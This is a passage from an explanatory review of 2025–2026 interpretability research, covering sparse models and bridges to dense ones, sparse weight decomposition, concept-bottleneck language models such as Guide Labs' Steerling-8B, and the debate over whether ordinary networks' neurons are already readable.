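Because the sparse model's neurons are known, Korznikov and colleagues could also use it to test post hoc tools. They gave a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder the correct number of neurons and the correct limit on how many were active. For each neuron, they compared the vector it adds to the residual stream with the closest vector the tool found. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder. Using the layer's input as well as its output evidently helps, but even the transcoder did not fully recover the neurons.

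### Bridges to a dense model

Since dense models need so much less compute, researchers would like to apply the same ideas to models that already exist. In an undated forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the need to train a new model a downside of the method. He likes it because zero weights guarantee circuits free of interference weights (connections that are only a side effect of superposition).

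Gao and colleagues therefore trained some sparse models as partners to a dense one. A pair of translators, which they call a bridge, connects the two models before each attention or MLP block. One translator turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other does the reverse. Training penalizes translation errors. It also includes runs that begin in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, and penalizes any difference between their final predictions and the dense model's. The sparse model thus has to produce the same answers as the dense model and organize its computation in a similar way at each stage.

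The team tested the bridges by using them to steer a four-layer dense model. They found a channel in its sparse partner that encoded the type of quotation mark. They gave the dense model a double-quoted string, calculated how the channel would change if the string were single-quoted, and used a bridge to translate this change into the dense model. As they strengthened the change, the dense model's probability of closing with a single quotation mark rose steeply.

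The other test concerned how a line of code ends. Python needs a colon after "while True" and a new line after "return True". A channel in another sparse partner was strongly negative on lines that began with "if", "while" or "except". The team gave the dense model a "return True" line and moved this channel towards its value for "while True". The probability of a colon increased, but less sharply than in the quotation test.

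Both tests show that a variable from the sparse model corresponds to something that affects the dense model, but not that the dense model processes the variable through the same circuit. The team chose the two channels by hand and describes the work as preliminary. A bridge works much like a sparse autoencoder, with the sparse model's activations as its features, so some of the same errors are possible. The team suggests saving computation on a large model by training a sparse partner only on a narrow range of text, such as requests that a model might refuse.

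### Making a trained model sparse

Researchers can also make parts of a trained model sparse directly. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) did this for attention by training existing models further with a limit on how much their loss could rise. Afterward, GPT-2 used 0.22% of its attention connections between tokens, and OLMo, a more recent open model, used 0.44%. GPT-2's loss rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50, and OLMo's from 2.25 to about 2.29. OLMo also kept most of its performance on standard benchmarks. Sparse attention makes it much easier to see which tokens exchange information, but not what the MLPs calculate from it.

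Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, rewrote the weight matrices instead. They approximate a dense matrix W by the product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ AB

The product introduces a layer of intermediate units. Each unit reads a few inputs through a column of A, combines them into one number, and writes it to a few outputs through a row of B. For example, a four-by-four matrix in which every weight is 1 has 16 connections, but a single unit that adds the four inputs and sends the total to the four outputs produces the same outputs with 8.

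To find A and B, the method takes a sample of the activations h that normally enter the matrix, and minimizes the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²

for a fixed total number of nonzero weights. It therefore allows larger errors for inputs that the model rarely produces. A researcher can then rank the intermediate units by their effect on a task, and ablate them to find a circuit.

When the team replaced one matrix in GPT-2 small, the new units gave circuits with fewer edges than transcoder features did at the same loss. Dense factorizations that reproduced the matrix exactly needed more edges than the sparse factorization, so the reduction came from the zeros and not from the intermediate units alone. The result also held for single matrices in larger models, including a model with 27 billion parameters.

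Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small was harder because errors accumulated from layer to layer. The rewritten model's loss was 3.90 at first and 3.44 after the team trained its nonzero weights further. A sparse model that they trained from scratch, with the same number of nonzero weights, reached 3.45. It used 2.9 billion tokens of text, compared with 21 million for the rewritten model, though the rewritten model also benefited from what GPT-2 had already learned. On two of four tasks, the two models' circuits were similar in size and quality. On the other two, ablating the circuits in the model trained from scratch had almost no effect or even improved performance, whereas the rewritten model's circuits passed this ablation test.

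About 68% of the weights were zero in both of Yan and colleagues' models, compared with up to 99.9% in OpenAI's, and the model trained from scratch had no limit on its activations. Their comparison therefore doesn't cover OpenAI's most readable models. The evidence about what individual units mean is also thin. For each of six units from a circuit for comparing numbers, the team looked for a common theme in the text that activated it, and found one related to numbers or quantities for four of them.

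The method takes much less compute than sparse training, but it has two weaknesses of post hoc analysis. First, a circuit made of the new units belongs to an approximation of the original model, which may behave differently from the original on unusual inputs. Second, a matrix can be written as a sparse product in more than one way. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that a different sample of text, starting point or number of nonzero weights could produce different units.

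## 2026: language models trained to predict through named concepts

In OpenAI's sparse transformers, people still had to work out after training what each node meant. Concept bottlenecks avoid this, but people had to list and label the concepts, which limited the method to narrow tasks until language models became good enough to do much of that work.

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, used this approach to build text classifiers. They asked ChatGPT to list concepts for each possible answer, which gave 208 concepts for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They then used an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, to score how well each concept fitted each review. The researchers trained a language model to reproduce these scores in a layer with one neuron per concept, and a sparse linear layer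 to predict the answer from those neurons. The resulting classifier was right about 94.1% of the time on film reviews, compared with 94.6% for an ordinary model. On three other datasets, the two were also within a percentage point of each other.

The classifier's accuracy depended heavily on using the correct answers to adjust the concept labels. With the raw scores, it was right on only 90.1% of film reviews. Sun and colleagues therefore set a concept to zero whenever ChatGPT had listed it for an answer other than the correct one. If "great acting" is on the list for positive reviews, a negative review that praises the acting gets a zero for it. The neuron for "great acting" then learns to respond to the overall verdict as well as to the acting, so the adjustment builds concept leakage into the labels.

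*Concept Layers* (2025) criticizes these models for being specific to one task, relying on an outside language model for their concepts and having their bottleneck only at the last layer. Sun and colleagues also built a version that generates text, but a general-purpose language model needs concepts for almost everything people write about. Guide Labs tried to build such a model with Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that it released in February 2026 and described in a technical report in June. The model's reported results come from the company's own tests.

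### Five conditions

Madsen and colleagues define a concept as a pair, consisting of a variable that the model computes with and a description of it for people. An explanation divides an output among such variables. They call a model inherently interpretable, with respect to a particular kind of explanation, if its training ensures five conditions:

- Nativeness: the variables are part of the computation that produces the output.
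- Agreement: the explanation predicts, within some tolerance, how the output will change when someone changes a variable.
- Validity: such changes stay within the range of situations that training covered.
- Interpretation: the descriptions match what the variables encode.
- Coverage: the variables account for at least some minimum share of the output, and the explanation states how much it leaves out.

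Nativeness is close to the path test in the survey of intrinsic designs. A leaky concept can meet the first three conditions, which concern cause and effect, but not the fourth. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a variable called "sports" also carries information about gender, so its description is incomplete.

The definition doesn't specify the tolerance or the minimum share. Almost any model with a few named variables on its path could meet a low enough minimum share, so the label "inherently interpretable" is informative only when both values are given.

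### The concept module

Most of Steerling-8B is a transformer with 32 layers. At each position, the last layer produces a vector h of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model would compare h directly with an output vector for each word in its vocabulary to get that word's score. Steerling-8B has a concept module in between, which writes h as a sum of three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

k̂ = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + … (33,732 named concepts)

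û = u₁U₁ + u₂U₂ + … (101,196 discovered concepts)

Kᵢ is a learned vector for concept i, and kᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the concept is active at this position. The discovered concepts work the same way, but the model learns them without labels. The residual ε is what the two sums leave out. In the final model, at most 32 named and 128 discovered concepts contribute at a time.

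If W_y is the output vector for word y, its score is

score(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

so each named concept adds exactly kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y). In the following invented example, the model has to fill in the word after "This movie is", and four terms make up the scores of two candidates.

| Term | "great" | "terrible" |
|---|---|---|
| Named concept: film reviews | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Named concept: praise | 2.5 | −1.5 |
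| One discovered concept | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Residual | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Score | 4.8 | 1.0 |

The praise concept's contribution of 2.5 might be an activation of 0.5 multiplied by a product K·W of 5. The difference of 3.8 between the two scores makes "great" e³·⁸, or about 45, times as likely as "terrible".

Suppose a user tries to suppress praise by deleting that row. The score for "great" becomes 2.3 and the score for "terrible" becomes 2.5, so "terrible" is now the more likely word. Madsen and colleagues describe a real case in which subtracting a concept for publishing promoted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". Their method therefore lowers only the scores that the concept would raise. In the praise example, "great" falls to 2.3 and "terrible" stays at 1.0, which leaves "great" about 3.7 times as likely. The method also pushes the vectors in some earlier layers away from the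 concept.

### What the residual does

The sum is exact because the residual is defined as the remainder. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) had described an earlier design without a residual, so every prediction had to pass through the concepts. Guide Labs kept the residual after comparing the two designs in a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, where removing it clearly reduced capability. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, levelled off at about 31% without the residual and 36% with it.

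The residual ε, like the error nodes in an attribution graph, makes the three parts add up to h again, so the output head receives the same vector as it would without a concept module. Editing a concept therefore has an effect only if ε stays at its old value. Recalculating ε as the remainder after changing k₁ would restore the original h.

Steerling-8B differs from a model with a sparse autoencoder attached because Guide Labs trained the transformer and the module together. During training, the company randomly removed parts of the residual, which encouraged the model to represent information through the concepts. The release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This result is better evidence that the concepts matter than the exact sum is.

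The same h could also be a sum of different concepts. The module has about 135,000 concept vectors in 4,096 dimensions, so they must overlap, and the discovered ones share just 256 dimensions, a restriction that Guide Labs introduced to save parameters. This overlap counts against Madsen and colleagues' claim that the module avoids superposition because each concept has its own vector. But the network that chooses among the possible sums is part of the model, so there is a definite answer to which concepts the model used.

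### Labelling a trillion tokens

No existing list of concepts was broad enough, so Guide Labs built a labelling system called Atlas. Atlas split 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code, into 44 million short chunks. A language model from Mistral then gave each chunk about 10 to 15 free-form tags, which produced 14 million different tags.

Atlas then sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning, grouping "missing pet" with "missing dog", for example. It discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters, had the language model name the others, and merged near-duplicates. This left about 33,600 concepts describing a text's content, to which Guide Labs added roughly 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 related to alignment. The company trained a small classifier on 2.3 million chunks and used it to label about 11 billion chunks.

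The labels became less accurate at each step. A language model rated their relevance on a scale from 1 to 5, giving averages of 3.62 for the original tags, 3.50 for the concepts, and 2.94 for the classifier's labels on new text. Madsen and colleagues count a 2 as a success, although their instructions to the rating model define 2 as "weakly present/tangentially related". In small samples, human ratings were about 0.4 points higher.

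The researchers also tested whether the concepts made sense to people. Nine participants tried to name each concept from a list of words that were unusually common in chunks with that label. They found a recognizable concept in 55% of cases, were unsure in 27% and saw only noise in 17%. In a second, blind test, participants rated how well different names fitted these lists. Atlas's names scored 3.98 out of 5 and other participants' names 3.50, while the names of similar but wrong concepts scored 2.72 or less.

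The language model was evidently good at naming groups of texts. But the study did not involve Steerling-8B, so it can't show that Steerling-8B's variables mean what these names suggest.

### Training with concept labels

Guide Labs added three terms to the usual loss for predicting words. The first trains the model to detect the named concepts. Since Atlas labels whole chunks, the training procedure first calculates the probability that a concept appears at least once:

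p(concept in chunk) = 1 − (1 − k at token 1)(1 − k at token 2)…

For three tokens with activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. If the label is present, training pushes this probability towards 1 without specifying which token should be responsible.

The second term trains the discovered concepts to reconstruct what is left of h after subtracting the correct named concepts. The third penalizes correlations between the named and discovered parts, so that they don't carry the same information. This penalty detects only linear relationships, which is enough to separate the two parts' average contributions to a score but doesn't rule out nonlinear overlap.

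To reduce leakage, Guide Labs often replaced the model's concept activations with the correct labels during training, much as Koh and colleagues did in their independent bottleneck. The share of activations replaced fell from 100% to 50% during pretraining, then to zero in a shorter second stage, so that the model learned to use its own activations.

When Guide Labs reduced the replacements to zero during pretraining in a test on the smaller model, capability was unaffected, but the concepts matched their names much less closely. A language model rated the match at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when half the activations were still replacements. Without the replacements, learning to predict words evidently moved the variables away from their intended meanings. The final model again uses its own graded activations, so it could still leak information in the way Mahinpei and colleagues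 found with handwritten digits.

### Why the model fills in masked words

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model, to restore masked tokens rather than predict the next one. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens, filling in each block in any order and taking all earlier blocks into account.

The company chose this design partly to meet the validity condition. To measure how much the word "incredible" affects the ending of a review, a researcher can compare the model's output with and without that word. An ordinary model isn't trained to represent a missing word, so its response to a blank may be arbitrary, whereas Steerling-8B was trained with masks throughout.

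Guide Labs takes the measurement with integrated gradients, which moves a word's vector in small steps from the mask to the word and adds up the effects on the output score. Both ends of this path occur in training, but a vector halfway between the mask and "incredible" never does, so the path only partly supports the argument by Madsen and colleagues that it stays within the kind of input the model was trained on. Simply masking the word would meet their third condition more clearly.

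Guide Labs also offers to trace each output to training data. The release announcement describes this as finding the data that "drove the output". According to the technical report, the system retrieves passages that resemble the output, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that those passages caused it.

### Capability and compute

To measure the interpretability cost, Guide Labs trained four families of models: next-token and diffusion models, each with and without a concept module. Their transformers had between 9 million and 5.7 billion parameters. The company then fitted a standard formula to the results of each family:

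L(P, D) = L∞ + A/Pᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training tokens.

Based on the smaller diffusion models with concepts, the formula predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B. The measured loss was 2.72, which means the model's perplexity was about 12% higher than predicted. A simpler extrapolation was much less accurate, giving a loss of 2.25.

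Ismail and colleagues called interpretability a "fixed tax", and Madsen and colleagues likewise conclude that the penalty does not grow with scale. This is plausible partly because the concept list stays the same size while the transformer grows, so the module's share of the parameters falls from about 89% in the smallest model to 4% in Steerling-8B.

However, the fits are weaker evidence than the close prediction suggests. Madsen and colleagues say the study covers three orders of magnitude of compute, but the smaller concept models used from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of roughly 30. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these. The estimate of L∞ for diffusion models with concepts is 1.94, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.14 to 2.47.

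For next-token models, adding concepts lowered the estimate of L∞ from 1.86 to 1.19. Madsen and colleagues attribute the steep improvement with size to the huge concept list, which impairs the smallest models. This is more likely than the literal reading of the estimate, that readable models would eventually predict text better than ordinary ones. If this explanation is right, the slopes are little help in estimating how much concepts worsen large models' predictions. The most direct test would be an 8-billion-parameter model with the same data and training and no concept module, but the technical report does not include one.

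Guide Labs instead compared Steerling-8B with other open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table shows average scores on two sets of benchmarks. The second set tests versions of the models trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base version, seven tests | Instruction version, six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 33.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 37.4% |
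| Llama 3 8B | 60.0% | 55.4% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% | not tested |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 54.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 51.7% |

The base version of Steerling-8B scored about 11% below the average of the other models, in line with the company's summary. The gap was 26% for the instruction version. The other models date from 2023 to early 2025 and are far behind the best models of late 2026.

Training mistakes unrelated to the concepts explain some of the gap. Late in pretraining, Guide Labs masked so much of the text that the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. The training data also contained little mathematics or code. A second stage of training, with 150 billion more tokens, corrected much of this and raised the MMLU score by 17 percentage points. Because these mistakes and differences in data and compute also affect the comparison, it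 gives no clean estimate of how much making a model readable lowers its performance.

### Does readability improve with scale?

Madsen and colleagues also claim that models with a concept module become easier to understand as they grow. They tracked four measures. Concept loss is the error in detecting named concepts, and independence loss is the correlation between the named and discovered parts. Concept contribution is the share of a word's score that comes from concepts rather than the residual. Alignment is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the words a concept promotes match the concept's name.

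All four improved with compute in the smaller models of both kinds. The company then predicted the values for Steerling-8B twice, once from total compute alone and once from the numbers of parameters and training tokens.

| Measure | Better if | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
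| Concept contribution | higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Alignment | higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Steerling-8B did better on independence than the first prediction but much worse than the second, even though the second method had fitted the smaller models more closely. In the compute-only fit, the 90% confidence interval for the independence loss at unlimited compute runs from 0 to 3.7. That range includes every value the company reports for the model at any stage of training, so the fit is little help in predicting a larger model's loss. Steerling-8B's alignment was below both predictions.

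The accurate prediction of concept loss is less impressive than it looks, because the loss is an average over 33,732 labels, almost all of which are absent from any given chunk. If 8 labels apply, about the average in the company's test of its classifier, a model that assigned every label the same small probability would already have a loss of about 0.0022. The release announcement gives a more useful figure, an AUC of 0.962 for detecting named concepts in new text. But Ismail and colleagues found that detection AUC stayed flat across models of different sizes.

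Steerling-8B's training also shows that readability depends on more than scale. Its independence loss was low for most of pretraining, then rose sharply in the final third. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to heavy masking and the falling share of correct labels. The loss was 1.91 at the end of pretraining, 1.55 after the second stage, and 2.86 after the company trained the model to follow instructions. Alignment was highest, near 4, in the first third of pretraining. The title of Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* therefore seems premature. The smaller models show a trend, but one large model is not enough to establish that it continues.

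### How much comes from named concepts

The most important readability figure is the concept contribution of 0.876. For each predicted word, Guide Labs calculates

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

and averages the results. In the film example, the named concepts add 3.5 to the score of "great", the discovered concept 0.8 and the residual 0.5, so the concept contribution is 4.3/4.8, or about 0.90. It would be the same if the named concepts had added 0.8 and the discovered one 3.5. The technical report gives only the combined figure for Steerling-8B, which leaves open whether concepts with names chosen in advance account for most of the 0.876 or for a small part.

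Three observations suggest that the discovered concepts are important. Training assigns them everything in h that the correct named concepts don't explain. The named concepts mostly describe topics, which would rarely help decide whether the next word should be "the" or "of". In the smaller model, restricting the vectors of the discovered concepts to 256 dimensions reduced the concept contribution from about 0.90 to 0.80, without any change to the design of the named concepts.

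Guide Labs names the discovered concepts after training. Its *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes looking at the words each concept promotes most and choosing a label that fits them. The company found concepts for British spelling, typing errors and words for "you" in six languages. Most discovered concepts had coherence scores of around 0.20 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for concepts named before training. A language model rated both groups as similarly clear and useful, though Korznikov and colleagues' random baselines are a reason not to rely on such ratings.

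Three-quarters of the concepts in Steerling-8B were discovered during training, and they need the same kind of interpretation afterward as the features of a sparse autoencoder. Madsen and colleagues argue that a fixed list of concepts keeps explanations from changing between training runs. Such a list does give every run the same named concepts, but the discovered ones could differ, and the company has reported no comparison between random seeds.

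### The transformer below the module

The main objection to calling Steerling-8B interpretable is that the module explains only the model's last step. The 32 layers that produce h, with about 96% of the parameters, are as opaque as those of any other transformer. Madsen and colleagues accept this, describing inherent interpretability as a guarantee for specific questions that "does not mean total mechanistic transparency".

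For a review that ends "Don't doubt it, this movie is", the module might show that the praise concept raised the score of "great". It would not show how the model combined "don't" and "doubt" to activate that concept. Ismail and colleagues apply integrated gradients to a concept's activation to find which input words affected it. Like a saliency map, this would identify "don't" and "doubt" as important without showing what the model did with them.

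A concept may also be active because the model has already found the answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas, researchers showed that features for Texas helped to produce "Austin". Suppose Steerling-8B gave the same answer and its module showed a concept for Texas. The transformer might have identified the state first and then the capital. Or it might have retrieved "Austin" directly, and the module then detected Texas because text about Austin usually has that label. In both cases the concept would add to the score of "Austin", and the explanation would look the same.

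This matters less for some uses. A publisher that wants to keep a topic out of a model's output needs to know which concepts raise the scores of related words, but not how the model arrived at those concepts. For someone who wants to know why the model reached a conclusion, the module mainly provides a better starting point for the mechanistic methods researchers already use on ordinary transformers.

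### Whether the names can be trusted

A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises a different objection. If a company trains a model's activations to match labels, the model might look interpretable without the labelled concepts affecting its decisions. More generally, training on an interpretability signal risks improving the signal without improving what it was meant to measure.

The objection as stated is partly wrong, because a concept's term in the sum does affect the score if the residual stays fixed. But it is still fair to ask whether altering a concept changes the model's behaviour much, and whether the behaviour changes in the way the concept's name suggests. Guide Labs answers both questions with interventions. For example, its *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes a case where a prompt led the model to give instructions for explosive devices, and Guide Labs found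 the concepts behind that output and suppressed them while the model ran.

The technical report describes a more systematic test. The company chose 72 concepts at random and steered the model towards each one by adding the concept's vector to the activations in some of the model's layers. A language model rated from 0 to 2 how strongly the resulting text expressed the concept, and separately how well written it was.

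| Method | Concept present | Text quality |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering after the second stage | 1.25 | 1.06 |

The increase from 0.03 to 1.07 is good evidence that many concept vectors influence the model's writing roughly as their names suggest. But about a third of the concepts never became active in the module, no matter how strongly the company steered toward them, and steering produced worse text than a simple prompt did. Madsen and colleagues explain that pretraining had never included such changes to the activations. Steering the pretrained model therefore did not meet the validity condition as they define it.

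In the second stage, they therefore trained the model to respond when they added a concept's vector, and to use words typical of that concept. This could have made the steering test too easy, since the model was learning the behaviour that the test measures. But the steering exercises seem to have had little effect on the concept score, which was 1.21 without them and 1.24 with them in a shorter trial of the second stage. Text quality rose from 0.99 to 1.14.

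The test also did not include a comparison with steering vectors from an ordinary model. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* argues that built-in concepts have an advantage because the effects of changing two activations in an ordinary model may not add up. The effects of two changes add up exactly in the concept module. But the company's test added vectors in earlier layers, whose nonlinear operations can make two changes interact, so exact addition is not guaranteed for the method it tested.

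Steering is also a weak test for leakage. If a variable called "sports" also carried information about gender, increasing it would still make the model write about sports. A better test would be to replace the finished model's activations with the correct labels, as Koh and colleagues did with X-rays, and see whether its predictions get worse. Worse predictions could mean that the activations carry information not described by their names, although errors in the labels could have the same effect. Guide Labs made such replacements throughout pretraining but has not reported this test on the finished model.

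## Late 2026: the claim that ordinary networks are already readable

Sparse autoencoders, sparse weights and concept modules are all based on the belief that an ordinary network is too tangled to read directly. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long, informal essay that he calls a working hypothesis. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* and *Curve Circuits* at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup. He argues that a network's own neurons and circuits are its readable parts. If he is right, researchers can understand a network without using a second one to extract readable features or giving up capability for a readable design.

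### InceptionV1 again

The superposition hypothesis relied heavily on two examples from InceptionV1, and Cammarata now thinks that he and his co-authors misread both. In one, a neuron that detects cars feeds several neurons in the next layer that mainly detect dogs. *Zoom In* treated this as a way of storing the car feature in the dog neurons for later layers to read out. Cammarata says that nothing in the network reads that combination, and he knows of no second published circuit with the same structure.

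The other example is the neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*, he now thinks it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Olah and colleagues had seen no sign of a shared property in the images they generated, so the new interpretation is open to dispute.

Retraining the network gave stronger evidence. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata added ordinary architectural improvements, which engineers had since developed to help deep layers learn, and kept the model's size and training data the same. In the new version, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. A shortage of neurons therefore can't fully explain why the original ones were so hard to interpret.

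He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, where a large one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. This is evidence against the idea that networks pack unrelated features together when they run short of neurons, since the smallest versions would then be the hardest to read.

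An image classifier is a favourable case, though, because it sorts photographs into categories that people have already named, and its last layer feeds directly into that decision. Elhage and colleagues had expected language models to need superposition because text contains a huge number of very rare features, and studying InceptionV1 can't test that.

### One main job per neuron

For language, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The audits count "neuron poles" rather than neurons, because a neuron in this kind of model can push in two directions. Its activation is the product of two terms:

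a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

Here x is the input to the MLP, g and u are the neuron's two lists of weights, and SiLU(z) = z × sigmoid(z). The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed vector. If g·x is 3 and u·x is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If u·x is −2 instead, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts the same multiple of w. If g·x is −3, SiLU(g·x) is close to zero, so the activation is only about 0.3 in size for either value of u·x. Positive and negative activations can have different functions, so it makes sense to describe them separately.

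Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for mixtures of experts and for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

The figures from 2023 were very different. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. When Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in their one-layer language model on a 14-point scale, the median score was 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis.

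The rise from 1.7% to 90% combines changes in the models, the tools and the definition of success. To separate these effects, researchers would have to apply the new tools to the old models. Cammarata gives an example of how much the tools matter. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have several unrelated functions, but the tool's analysis covered only the text before each activation. Much of the time, the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat".

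The threshold for weak activations also affects the count. The *Titanic* neuron responds more weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines. One person might count these and the *Titanic* as a single theme, and another as three. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on such choices. He removed the score from a draft, then restored it because early reviewers felt lost without a rough number.

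### Recursive generalization

Many neurons still respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new uses from earlier ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might conclude that the network had put two unrelated things together to save space. *Multimodal Neurons*, a 2021 paper he co-wrote, introduced the idea, but he had not yet watched neurons develop during training.

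Recursive generalization predicts that each new use of a neuron is close to an earlier one. Under superposition, by contrast, many other combinations of uses would have worked almost equally well, so a researcher can learn very little from the combination a neuron has.

The two accounts disagree less about whether neurons should be shared. In Bricken and colleagues' example of one neuron and four features, the model did better if the neuron responded to two features, and the loss was the same for every pair. A neuron that grows outward from one feature would presumably reach a related one first. Sharing would still save neurons, but a person could make sense of the result.

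The account's weakness is that a long enough chain can connect almost any two things. The observations during training help because they show the order in which the uses appeared. A further check would be to show people unlabeled pairs of uses, some from the same neuron and some from different neurons, and compare how often they find a connection in each kind.

### First reactions

The essay spread beyond the field. *MIT Technology Review* quoted one researcher who called it a major moment in scientific history. *Media Monitor* also lists several sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford said it was little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and thought the essay gave the public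 an unrealistic view of the field.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because a list of what each neuron responds to doesn't explain how hundreds of thousands of them produce an answer together. Cammarata says that the importance of combinations is an open question, and that some readers have taken his claims too far.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in whether ordinary networks are already readable. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* (2026) that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with the company, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

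### The neuron-basis study

Potts's complaint was harder to make after November 10, when Goodfire published measurements of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts with 35 billion parameters. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, considers three ways neurons could be the wrong units of analysis: single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, they might respond strongly to too many different things, or no description might be precise enough to predict their activity.

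The team first tested how many activations matter by setting the weakest 92.2% of each token's activations in the selected experts to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2.0, that would be an increase of 0.058, which would raise perplexity by about 6%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

Next, the team looked at what neurons do, as well as which texts activate them. For each strong activation, it traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons it affected, then grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one far more important than the rest, and the others had only a few. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

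One neuron for Colorado has a rare "Tornado" mode. The two words end in the same letters, and Colorado also has tornadoes, so there are at least two possible connections between them. Tracing the computation is therefore a better test than asking whether the topics seem related. The two words share a mechanism if the same earlier neurons activate the neuron in both cases and the same later ones use its output. Otherwise, the neuron has two roles, even if the association looks natural.

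Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A language model that saw only a neuron's description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Another test replaced the neuron's real activation on each token with a guess based on the description. Compared with ablating the neuron, guesses in the range of strong activations lowered the loss by 73% as much as perfect values would have. Agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

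The 95% figure comes from an easy comparison. Random text rarely mentions Colorado, so a description such as "places in the western United States" might score almost as well as "Colorado". The same accuracy would also be less useful in a search for rare events. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to 1 passage in 1,000 and the judge is wrong about 5% of passages of either kind. Among 1,000 passages, the judge would flag about 50 by mistake along with the one real case. The simulation test is more demanding because it requires the right strength on the right token and measures the effect on the model's predictions.

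High scores also need a baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) shows that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Tigges and colleagues include random directions as baselines. Each combines many neurons in arbitrary proportions, so it should have less orderly roles than a single neuron if neurons are the model's natural units. The difference between the scores of neurons and random directions is more informative than the neurons' scores alone.

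### Larger models use more neurons

All of Tigges and colleagues' sparsity figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applies the same test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it measures how many neurons have to stay active on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%.

In every family of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about 20 times as many.

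| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
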